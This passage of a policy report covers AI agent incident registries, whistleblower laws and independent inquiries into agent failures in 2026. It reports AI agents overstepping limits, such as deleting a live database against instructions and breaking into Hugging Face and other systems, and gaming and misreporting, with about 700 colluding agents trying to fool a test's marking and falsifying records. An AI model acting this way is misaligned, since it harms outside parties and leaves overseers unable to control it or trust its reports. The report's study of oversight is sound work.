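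The registry separates realised harm from harm that was only shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry counts this as realised harm, but not EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because there was no evidence that EchoLeak had harmed a customer.

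In 336 of the records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage mostly reflects how the events came to light.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Researcher's report of a vulnerability | 164 | 2 |
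| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| **All** | **336** | **81** |

Researchers supplied 242 of the 336 records, and only three of those involved harm. Across all the records, 24% involved harm. If researchers had supplied twice as many records, with the same proportion involving harm, the overall share would have fallen to about 15% without any agent becoming safer. A single research website was the main source of 75 records. Excluding those records raises the share to 31%, and excluding records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

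The same effect can make fully autonomous agents look much more dangerous than assistants. Autonomous agents caused harm in 54% of their records, and assistants in 8%. But researchers supplied most of the records about assistants. Without the researchers' cases, autonomous agents caused harm in 30 of 33 records and assistants in 6 of 7. Seven records are too few to show that the two are equally dangerous, but the original gap is not evidence that autonomy causes harm.

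Kumar and colleagues warn that none of these figures is a failure rate. They chose their sources by hand, and nobody knows how often agents ran without trouble. Companies with active bounty programmes look worse because more of their flaws become public. The sources are not independent, so the overlap between them cannot be used to estimate how many cases are missing. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so there is no independent measure of their reliability. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents and could benefit from a frightening collection, though the paper's warnings do not seem written to promote those products.

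The full collection contains 92 failures that occurred without an attacker, 87 of which caused harm. Of the 92, 44 involved systems without generative AI, mostly physical machines. In another ten, the agent itself did not take the harmful action. The table covers the remaining 38, which include cases where agents deleted files or published things without being instructed to.

These cases are a good reason to change how companies test their agents. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all of which are prompt injections. An agent could pass every test and still delete a customer's database, as Replit's did, or cancel a stranger's hotel booking. Tests for such failures would have to include fully booked hotels, broken forms and excessive permissions, without an attacker.

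The registry is much less useful for explaining why a particular agent failed. Public sources do not show whether any safeguard worked in 390 of the 487 records, and none of the records establish what access the agent's tools had. Four of the six well-known cases of 2026 happened before the registry's closing date but became public after it.

### Agents with no provider behind them

Some agents run on models that anyone can download. The model's developer cannot see what a copy does on someone else's computer, and there may be no company that sells or supports the finished agent. If there isn't, a victim may have nobody to complain to, and nobody will file the failure reports that a law requires from providers.

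New York's law identifies the developers it covers by the computing power and money that went into training their models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, which summarises a policy memo they wrote in October, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this misses much of the danger from agents. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that downloadable models could run a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and let it change its strategy as it spread. By early 2026 people had also deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of which can browse the web or control a computer.

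Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently an agent acts, where it works and which tools it has. They would collect reports from the whole chain of companies and people involved. For a downloaded agent, that chain could include the website that hosts the model, the author of the software around it, the company renting out the computer it runs on and the business that deployed the agent. Each could respond differently to a warning. The software's author could release a safer version and the website could add a notice, but neither could recall the copies people already have.

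A duty to report would have to allow for the size of the organisation. A volunteer who gives software away cannot run a department for incident reports. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong standards for conflicts of interest. Someone who uses an agent to commit crimes won't report them, so the report will probably have to come from the victim or from a company whose systems the agent used.

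### Agents that file reports

A report could also come from another agent. If the hotel in Lisbon used an agent to handle reservations, that agent would see the cancellation as it happened. It could notice that the travel agency was cancelling a booking the agency had never made, and alert the hotel or an outside body. Chan and colleagues, in their work on infrastructure for agents, suggest that agents could become a valuable source of reports because they will interact with so many others. They could report on agents that run on people's own computers, where no company is monitoring them.

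The false murder tip shows one way this could go wrong, since the model needed only a web form to send it. An agent can easily write thousands of plausible reports, while a person may need hours to check one. Attackers could also flood a regulator with false reports to distract it from a real incident, and a company could use them to damage a competitor.

One partial remedy is to link each reporting agent to a person or company. If a thousand copies of an agent report the same cancellation, the recipient can see that the copies all belong to one hotel chain and treat their reports as one. It can also ignore a source that has repeatedly sent false reports. But requiring every reporter to be identifiable would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, so it would be better to require this only of agents.

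Another remedy is to check reports before they reach the people who have to act on them. Anthropic does something similar with software flaws that its Claude models find in widely used free programs. Outside security firms examine the findings and notify the programs' maintainers. This spares the maintainers many false alarms, but it takes a lot of skilled work that somebody has to pay for.

Agents may also report their own failures unreliably. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. An agent's account of what it or another copy of the same model did is therefore much weaker evidence than a log from someone else's system. The hotel's agent would be most useful if it reported facts that a person could quickly check, such as the booking number, the time of the cancellation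 and the account that made it.

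## Reports from employees

An activity log records what an agent did, but rarely what people decided to do about it. OpenAI's logs could show that agents took control of an internal service on 5 July, but probably not whether anyone objected when the company resumed its tests two days later. An employee might know whether anyone objected. Employees might also know that a team skipped a test to meet a release date, or that lawyers decided to keep an incident from the regulator.

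Outsiders can rarely find out about such decisions. They can't tell whether a company skipped a test or ran it and never published the results. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a company's own staff are among the few people who know whether it has filed one.

### The 2024 exit agreements

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements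 kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were legal.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven large developers in mid-2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to inform covered employees of their rights, but not to publish their policies, so outsiders may still be unable to compare those policies.

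### Manager, board, regulator, press

An employee's first step is usually to tell a manager. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds protection for reporting some dangers even when no law has been broken, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition is unclear, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

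A concern can also reach the board without going through a manager. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates. At least once a quarter, officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses, except those that accuse them personally. Employees may not stay anonymous, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company to look for the author of a report. If only six people had access to the log in question, for example, the company could easily narrow down who wrote the report.

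Under SB 53, the regulators that covered employees can approach are the state's Attorney General and any "federal authority", a phrase that LawAI warns may not include members of Congress. That could soon matter more. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should at least show whether employees report to the office.

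In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 lets people report through their employer's channel, to a national authority, or both at once. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to how the Directive applies to the AI Act, explain that organisations with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel. These organisations must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

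The AI Office has had its own reporting tool since November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. However, Koivula and Koch expect national authorities to offer the strongest legal protection, because the Directive takes effect through national law.

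Going to the press is the riskiest route. SB 53 does not explicitly protect it, even when danger is imminent. The Directive does, but normally only if the employee has already reported the problem to the employer or an authority and has not had an adequate response within three months. If an OpenAI employee in Europe had reported on 12 August that the company was staying silent about the Medicare breach, the three months would have ended on 12 November, seven weeks after Australia's prime minister told the public. The Directive would have protected the employee for going to the press sooner only under one of its exceptions, such as imminent danger to the public or good reason to fear retaliation for reporting to an authority.

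### An engineer and a break-in that nobody reports

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California discovers that, during a test, an agent guessed a password, entered a hotel chain's reservation system, read some bookings and left. The company fixes the test, concludes that it has no duty to report the event, and doesn't tell the hotels, but the engineer thinks somebody should tell them.

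California's general law protects her if she reasonably believes that the company's silence is illegal, even if she turns out to be wrong. It would be hard to show that her belief is reasonable here, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the agent deceived its developer. She would have a much better case if the agent had also falsified its log. Separately, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If the company's framework promised an investigation that never took place, any employee could report that violation.

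If the engineer accepts that the company has broken no law, she has to rely on SB 53's protection for reports of danger. She must be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Viewing some hotel bookings falls far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She would need evidence that the same agent could, for example, shut down a network of hospitals.

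The answer depends heavily on where she works and whether she is an employee.

| Law | Protection if no law has been broken | Contractors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Only if she reasonably believes one has | No | In force |
| SB 53 | Covered employees who reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger | No | In force |
| New York's general law | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes | In force |
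| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if she reasonably believes EU law has been breached | Yes | In force, and explicitly covers the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Some may be left out | Not law |

New York's law sets a much lower threshold than SB 53. LawAI notes that the law can cover a danger of significant harm to one person. But reading hotel bookings may not endanger anyone's health or safety, so the engineer could be unprotected in New York too.

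An engineer at the company's Dublin office might do better. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models, so she could report a suspected breach of that duty without having to show that the break-in was a "serious incident". According to Koivula and Koch, attempts to get round the purpose of a rule also count as breaches. But they think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, and the same doubt could apply to a test.

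The Directive protects only people whose working relationship falls under EU law, and SB 53 does not list the AI Office among its recipients of reports. The California engineer could still send the office a report, but would probably have to rely on its promise of confidentiality.

The largest gap in California's whistleblower protections is that they exclude contractors. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Yet AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation firms either, so Irregular would have had no protection under it if its clients had dropped it for reporting their break-ins to the state. The Directive is much broader.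 Article 4 (European Union, 2024) covers self-employed people and shareholders as well as employees, and the protection extends to subcontractors and suppliers.

### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect AI workers who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since it was sent to a committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time clearly including contractors. Neither version was law at the start of December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends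 on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would help the California engineer if the agent posed a substantial danger short of a catastrophe. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap matters because the only US laws on reporting AI incidents are currently state laws, so an employee who revealed that a company had hidden an incident from California might need protection under California law.

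### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two days earlier, the company's president had signed a White House accord in which companies committed to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Korbak had been a contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was part of it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

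The other two gave different accounts. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Balesni, who had worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people, said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details that would let outsiders judge these claims.

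Koch founded a group that supports AI whistleblowers and sees the case as an attack on outside scrutiny. That may be right, but a company can also have good reason to dismiss someone who shares confidential material. SB 53 protects employees' reports to certain recipients, and METR, a private nonprofit, is not one of them. An employee who told METR about a hidden incident would have weaker protection than one who told the Attorney General, even though METR might understand the report better. The three researchers also said that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. If so, METR's next investigation at OpenAI could be harder, since it will depend on staff being willing to answer its questions.

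The reason for a dismissal is difficult to prove. In January, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. But this helps only employees whose reports were protected, and a concern about child safety may not qualify if it doesn't involve a catastrophic risk.

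### Secrets, mistakes and live vulnerabilities

Companies worry that staff will reveal trade secrets. The EU allows a whistleblower to disclose one only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. California exempts employee reports from public records requests, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. These limits seem reasonable for reports to an authority, but they would not limit the damage if an employee gave training methods to a journalist, which is a good argument for treating disclosures to the press differently. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so employees working on military projects could have less protection.

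Employees can also be wrong. The engineer may not know that a colleague telephoned the hotels an hour after the break-in. A company can prevent some mistaken reports by telling staff what it has reported and to whom. Whistleblower laws protect employees whose mistaken beliefs were reasonable, but not those who invent accusations. SB 53 lets covered employees use the anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. As LawAI points out, an employee with an honest but weak suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

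Employees can reduce this risk by getting advice before reporting. Koch's group, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, runs a service that lets employees ask experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask, without naming the company or the hotels, whether an agent guessing a password in a test is alarming.

A report can also help attackers if it describes an unfixed weakness. The engineer can hold back the technical details until she has a secure channel, such as the AI Office's inbox, just as a provider can when warning a victim. LawAI finds no requirement that California's outside channels provide anonymity or confidentiality. This should worry companies as well as their employees.

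### What whistleblowing achieved elsewhere

Evidence on employee reports is much better for corporate fraud than for AI. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

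That percentage may be too high for whistleblowers in general, because those who keep their jobs have less reason to make their names public. The study also could not count frauds that nobody exposed. Still, it suggests that employees find frauds that professional inspectors miss, and that many of them suffer for reporting them.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where US law often gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The SEC has rewarded tips since 2010, and Koivula and Koch credit the programme with over $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions. That total may include sanctions for violations the SEC would have found without the tips.

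SB 53 offers no reward for reporting. The SEC's programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected. If California paid the same share of its maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the reward would be at most $300,000. Kokotajlo risked more than six times that amount by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

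## Independent investigation of serious failures

Somebody has to check an employee's warning against the evidence, but the company under suspicion owns most of the evidence about its AI agent. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of its evidence. The researchers and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research and was on contract to METR. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they agreed on 29 July to answer seven questions. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July.

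In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that their investigation was meant to take two days at OpenAI's offices. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Their second report pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back for 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set.

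By the end, the investigators had over 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. That is roughly 72 transcripts and 3,900 messages and files per investigator per day on site, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

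METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators value at about $400,000. METR could have afforded to pay for this, since its *Updates*, a list of its publications, mentions about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August. But only OpenAI could grant the unusually high usage limits that let the investigators get through the material in time.

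OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the start that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

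### What the inquiry added

In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be marked. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They went to great lengths to fool a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

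The difference affects what OpenAI has to fix. A company that thinks its agents are trying to get the answers will secure the answers, which does little to stop agents that attack other people's systems to learn about the marking.

The report also showed the public the scale of the incident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked, always on a small scale.

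The extra visits made the report more accurate. The investigators at first thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name an agent had chosen for itself, usually an agent that had organised much of the others' work. If they had spent only two days on the inquiry, they would probably have published that mistake.

### How independent it was

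Critics said that OpenAI's control over the scope, time and text left the inquiry with little independence. They had a good case on scope, because the investigators could not look into earlier incidents in training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July, six days after the end of the period OpenAI had chosen, a more capable OpenAI model hacked the company's internal systems. The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls this episode "far scarier" than the Hugging Face attack.

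OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope, so the inquiry could not investigate why staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, or who decided to resume testing on 7 July. Holding a provider accountable requires examining the company's conduct, but the inquiry covered only that of the agents.

Critics also objected to the methods. The investigators could not run the research prototype that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Most of the AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In the report's example of how this could mislead, one AI reader summarised a transcript without making clear that the agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators had a second reader review the case, it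 suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement and call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, its staff answered questions during a very busy period, and both return visits dealt with gaps that the investigators had pointed out.

They also admit that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, but stand by their conclusions.

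Readers can't tell which judgement calls these were. The main findings are probably sound, because they include 700 attacking agents and falsified records, which OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted to read about. But it would be a mistake to infer much from what the report stresses or leaves out.

METR kept its access after the August report. In October it published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, again conducted with someone from Redwood, and reported several new vulnerabilities. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have allowed the test after a harsher report.

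### What METR thinks investigators need

On 28 July, the day before the first visit to OpenAI, METR published its own proposal for how such inquiries should work. The Decoder summarises two groups of questions. The first concerns what happened:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on?
- How did the agent's reasoning change as the incident went on?
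- Did it try to deceive people, or work with other copies?
- Would it have done something worse in slightly different circumstances?

The second group of questions concerns the root cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. The OpenAI inquiry answered very few of these questions, though it answered many in the first group.

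To answer all of these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI tools for similar incidents. For the deepest inquiries, METR suggests retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

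A case at Anthropic shows why running the model matters. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and explained that they seemed to believe the targets were part of a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning text. Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs. An investigator with only the transcript could easily have accepted the company's first explanation.

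The same case suggests that some questions about root causes have no simple answer. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause, though it found that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem. Investigators should therefore be able to close an inquiry by reporting which causes they ruled out.

A company's agreement with outside investigators can limit what they publish from interviews with its employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo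 can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

That condition would be a serious weakness in an incident inquiry. An employee may be the only source for who knew about an alert and what they decided, and the company would have to confirm the employee's statement even when it was embarrassing. Apollo's right to mention a refusal helps somewhat, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

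Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving evaluators access equivalent to an employee's. Sam Altman had promised them this on 12 September. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but thinks they fall short of that promise.

### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR's second incident inquiry has better terms than its first. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate break-ins by Anthropic's models. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

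Preparing for the inquiry led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. A company that has to give its records to an outsider has a good reason to check that they are complete. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which led to a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

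METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. Its list of publications contained no report on these incidents in November, but the list also leaves out the Hugging Face report, so the absence is weak evidence. METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic covered the company's risk reports and the speed of its research.

METR's publication rights have improved since the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote at the time that they expected different terms in future. But even in November, METR found it difficult to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what the company wanted to protect.

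The incident inquiry is also separate from the broader access METR has had at Anthropic since October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic has said that its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it doesn't need Anthropic's money but can't do this kind of work unless AI companies give it access.

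### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency with about 400 staff, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on railways, roads and pipelines and at sea. It does not need to be invited. It can enter the site, take the wreckage and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records until investigators have finished with them. The law restricts the release of trade secrets, but companies cannot veto the findings.

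The NTSB is also separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and sets the rules for airlines. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault. The board publishes recommendations, but it can't fine anybody or order a repair. The government has 90 days to respond to recommendations addressed to it. The board's independence has limits, since the president appoints its members, and in 2025 President Trump removed the vice-chair, whose term had not ended.

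METR has a similar conflict on a smaller scale. On 26 June it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and about two weeks later that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If METR investigated whether evaluators should have seen the danger, it would have to judge its own work. The EU's AI Office has a different problem. It can fine the companies it investigates, so their employees have more reason to answer its questions through a lawyer.

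The companies involved in an accident still take part in the NTSB's investigations. The board appoints the airline, the manufacturer or a trade union as "parties" if they have technical knowledge it needs, and the FAA is always a party. Parties help collect facts under the board's direction and can propose conclusions, but they don't write the analysis. Lawyers and people with claims for compensation can't be parties. Courts can't use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

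Under this model, an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could have included both OpenAI and Hugging Face as parties. OpenAI would have explained its records, and Hugging Face could have checked them against its own log of more than 17,000 actions and objected if the two didn't match.

The arrangement works only if the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can discipline the parties. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing plane flown by Alaska Airlines. When Boeing gave reporters information from the investigation that June, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the evidence.

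The same accident shows that a subpoena can't obtain records a company doesn't have. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed and refitted the panel the previous September, but Boeing could find no record of who had done it, and it kept security footage for only 30 days. AI companies that delete their logs after 30 days would leave investigators with the same problem.

The table compares the terms. A dash means that none of the sources above gives them.

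| | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry | METR's proposal | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | OpenAI | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | – | The NTSB |
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, can be extended | Weeks or months | Usually one to two years |
| Period covered | Chosen by OpenAI | Goes beyond the dates of the incidents | Includes training | Chosen by the NTSB |
| Staff | Answered questions | May share confidential information | Interviews | Can be ordered to testify |
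| Running the models | Not the main one | – | All models involved | Not applicable |
| Company's control over the report | Can redact non-public information | – | – | No veto over findings |

One or two years is too long to wait for an explanation of an agent's behaviour, since the company may have replaced the model several times by then. The NTSB partly solves this by publishing a preliminary report, with facts but no conclusions, after about 30 days. The OpenAI inquiry took 28 days from the first visit to publication, so a preliminary report within about a month is realistic for AI too.

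### Proposals for compulsory inquiries

In September, Arnold and Llerena called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. Their analysis of California's law found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which summarises their Guardian article, quotes their objection that outsiders had examined the attack only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

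Congress also lacks this expertise. METR's president, Chris Painter, was one of the witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". METR knew much of what it did about the attack because OpenAI had invited it in.

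The proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, Arnold and Llerena would limit it to opening investigations upon "clear triggers" and examining only the incident that prompted them. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company would not face several investigations of the same event.

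The criteria for opening an investigation will determine whether an independent investigative body has any cases. In US aviation, an accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. A similar rule for AI would have covered none of the six well-known cases of 2026.

A rule that covered every break-in by an agent would have included four cases: Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, Anthropic's tests and Google's. It could also cover far more events than any agency could handle. If there were 1,000 such events a year and each site visit took 18 person-days, as the three-person visit to OpenAI did, the agency would need about 80 investigators for the visits alone.

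A narrower trigger could require a break-in and either falsified records or a fault that affected several companies. The Hugging Face case would qualify because of the falsified records, and the Anthropic and Google cases because of the shared fault in testing. A single inquiry could then have examined Irregular and all four of its clients, which no company could have arranged alone. But the Medicare breach would not clearly qualify, and it seems wrong to leave out an agent that took non-public data from a national health insurer. The agency should probably be required to investigate cases that meet the narrow trigger and allowed to investigate others, normally starting with a short factual inquiry.

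There would then be few full inquiries. If six people spent three months on each, and there were four a year, the agency would need six full-time investigators. The harder task is to find six people who understand how the leading companies train and monitor their models. Most people with that knowledge work for these companies or used to, and many of them own shares. The agency could bar people from investigating companies they have a stake in, but that would exclude some of the best candidates.

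Outside experts could fill part of the gap, as they sometimes do for the NTSB. An AI company could not refuse METR entry under a government order, but it could later drop METR from its voluntary evaluations. The agency should therefore be able to call on several organisations. OpenAI's four new assessors would not all be equally suitable. According to Mowshowitz, one of them, Goodfire, seems to be doing contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

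Without GovAI's proposed rule on preserving data, the logs the agency needs could be gone before it investigates, even if it has full legal powers.

Compulsory powers would also have done little to bring these failures to light sooner. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, an agency could have ordered every large AI company to search its logs, but OpenAI made the connection by itself four days later. In the Medicare case, the agency would have had nothing to investigate until somebody told it about the breach.

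## Which institutions receive the reports

From January 2027, a large US provider could have to report the same very serious failure to four state offices and the EU's AI Office. Three federal agencies and a White House task force also seek reports of such failures. These nine recipients have very different powers, and a report does little good if it reaches an office that can't question the provider, warn anyone or order a repair.

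### What each office can do with a report

In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under SB 53, the office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. But SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents or fine anyone, so if a company's short description leaves out something important, the office can only ask for it. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The office may learn more from these summaries than from the incident reports, because companies must send the summaries even when nothing has gone wrong.

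New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. These companies already have to report cyberattacks to the department within 72 hours, so its staff are used to questioning companies about such reports. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General both receive the report. This seems sensible, since the state's lawyers don't have to wait for another office to forward it.

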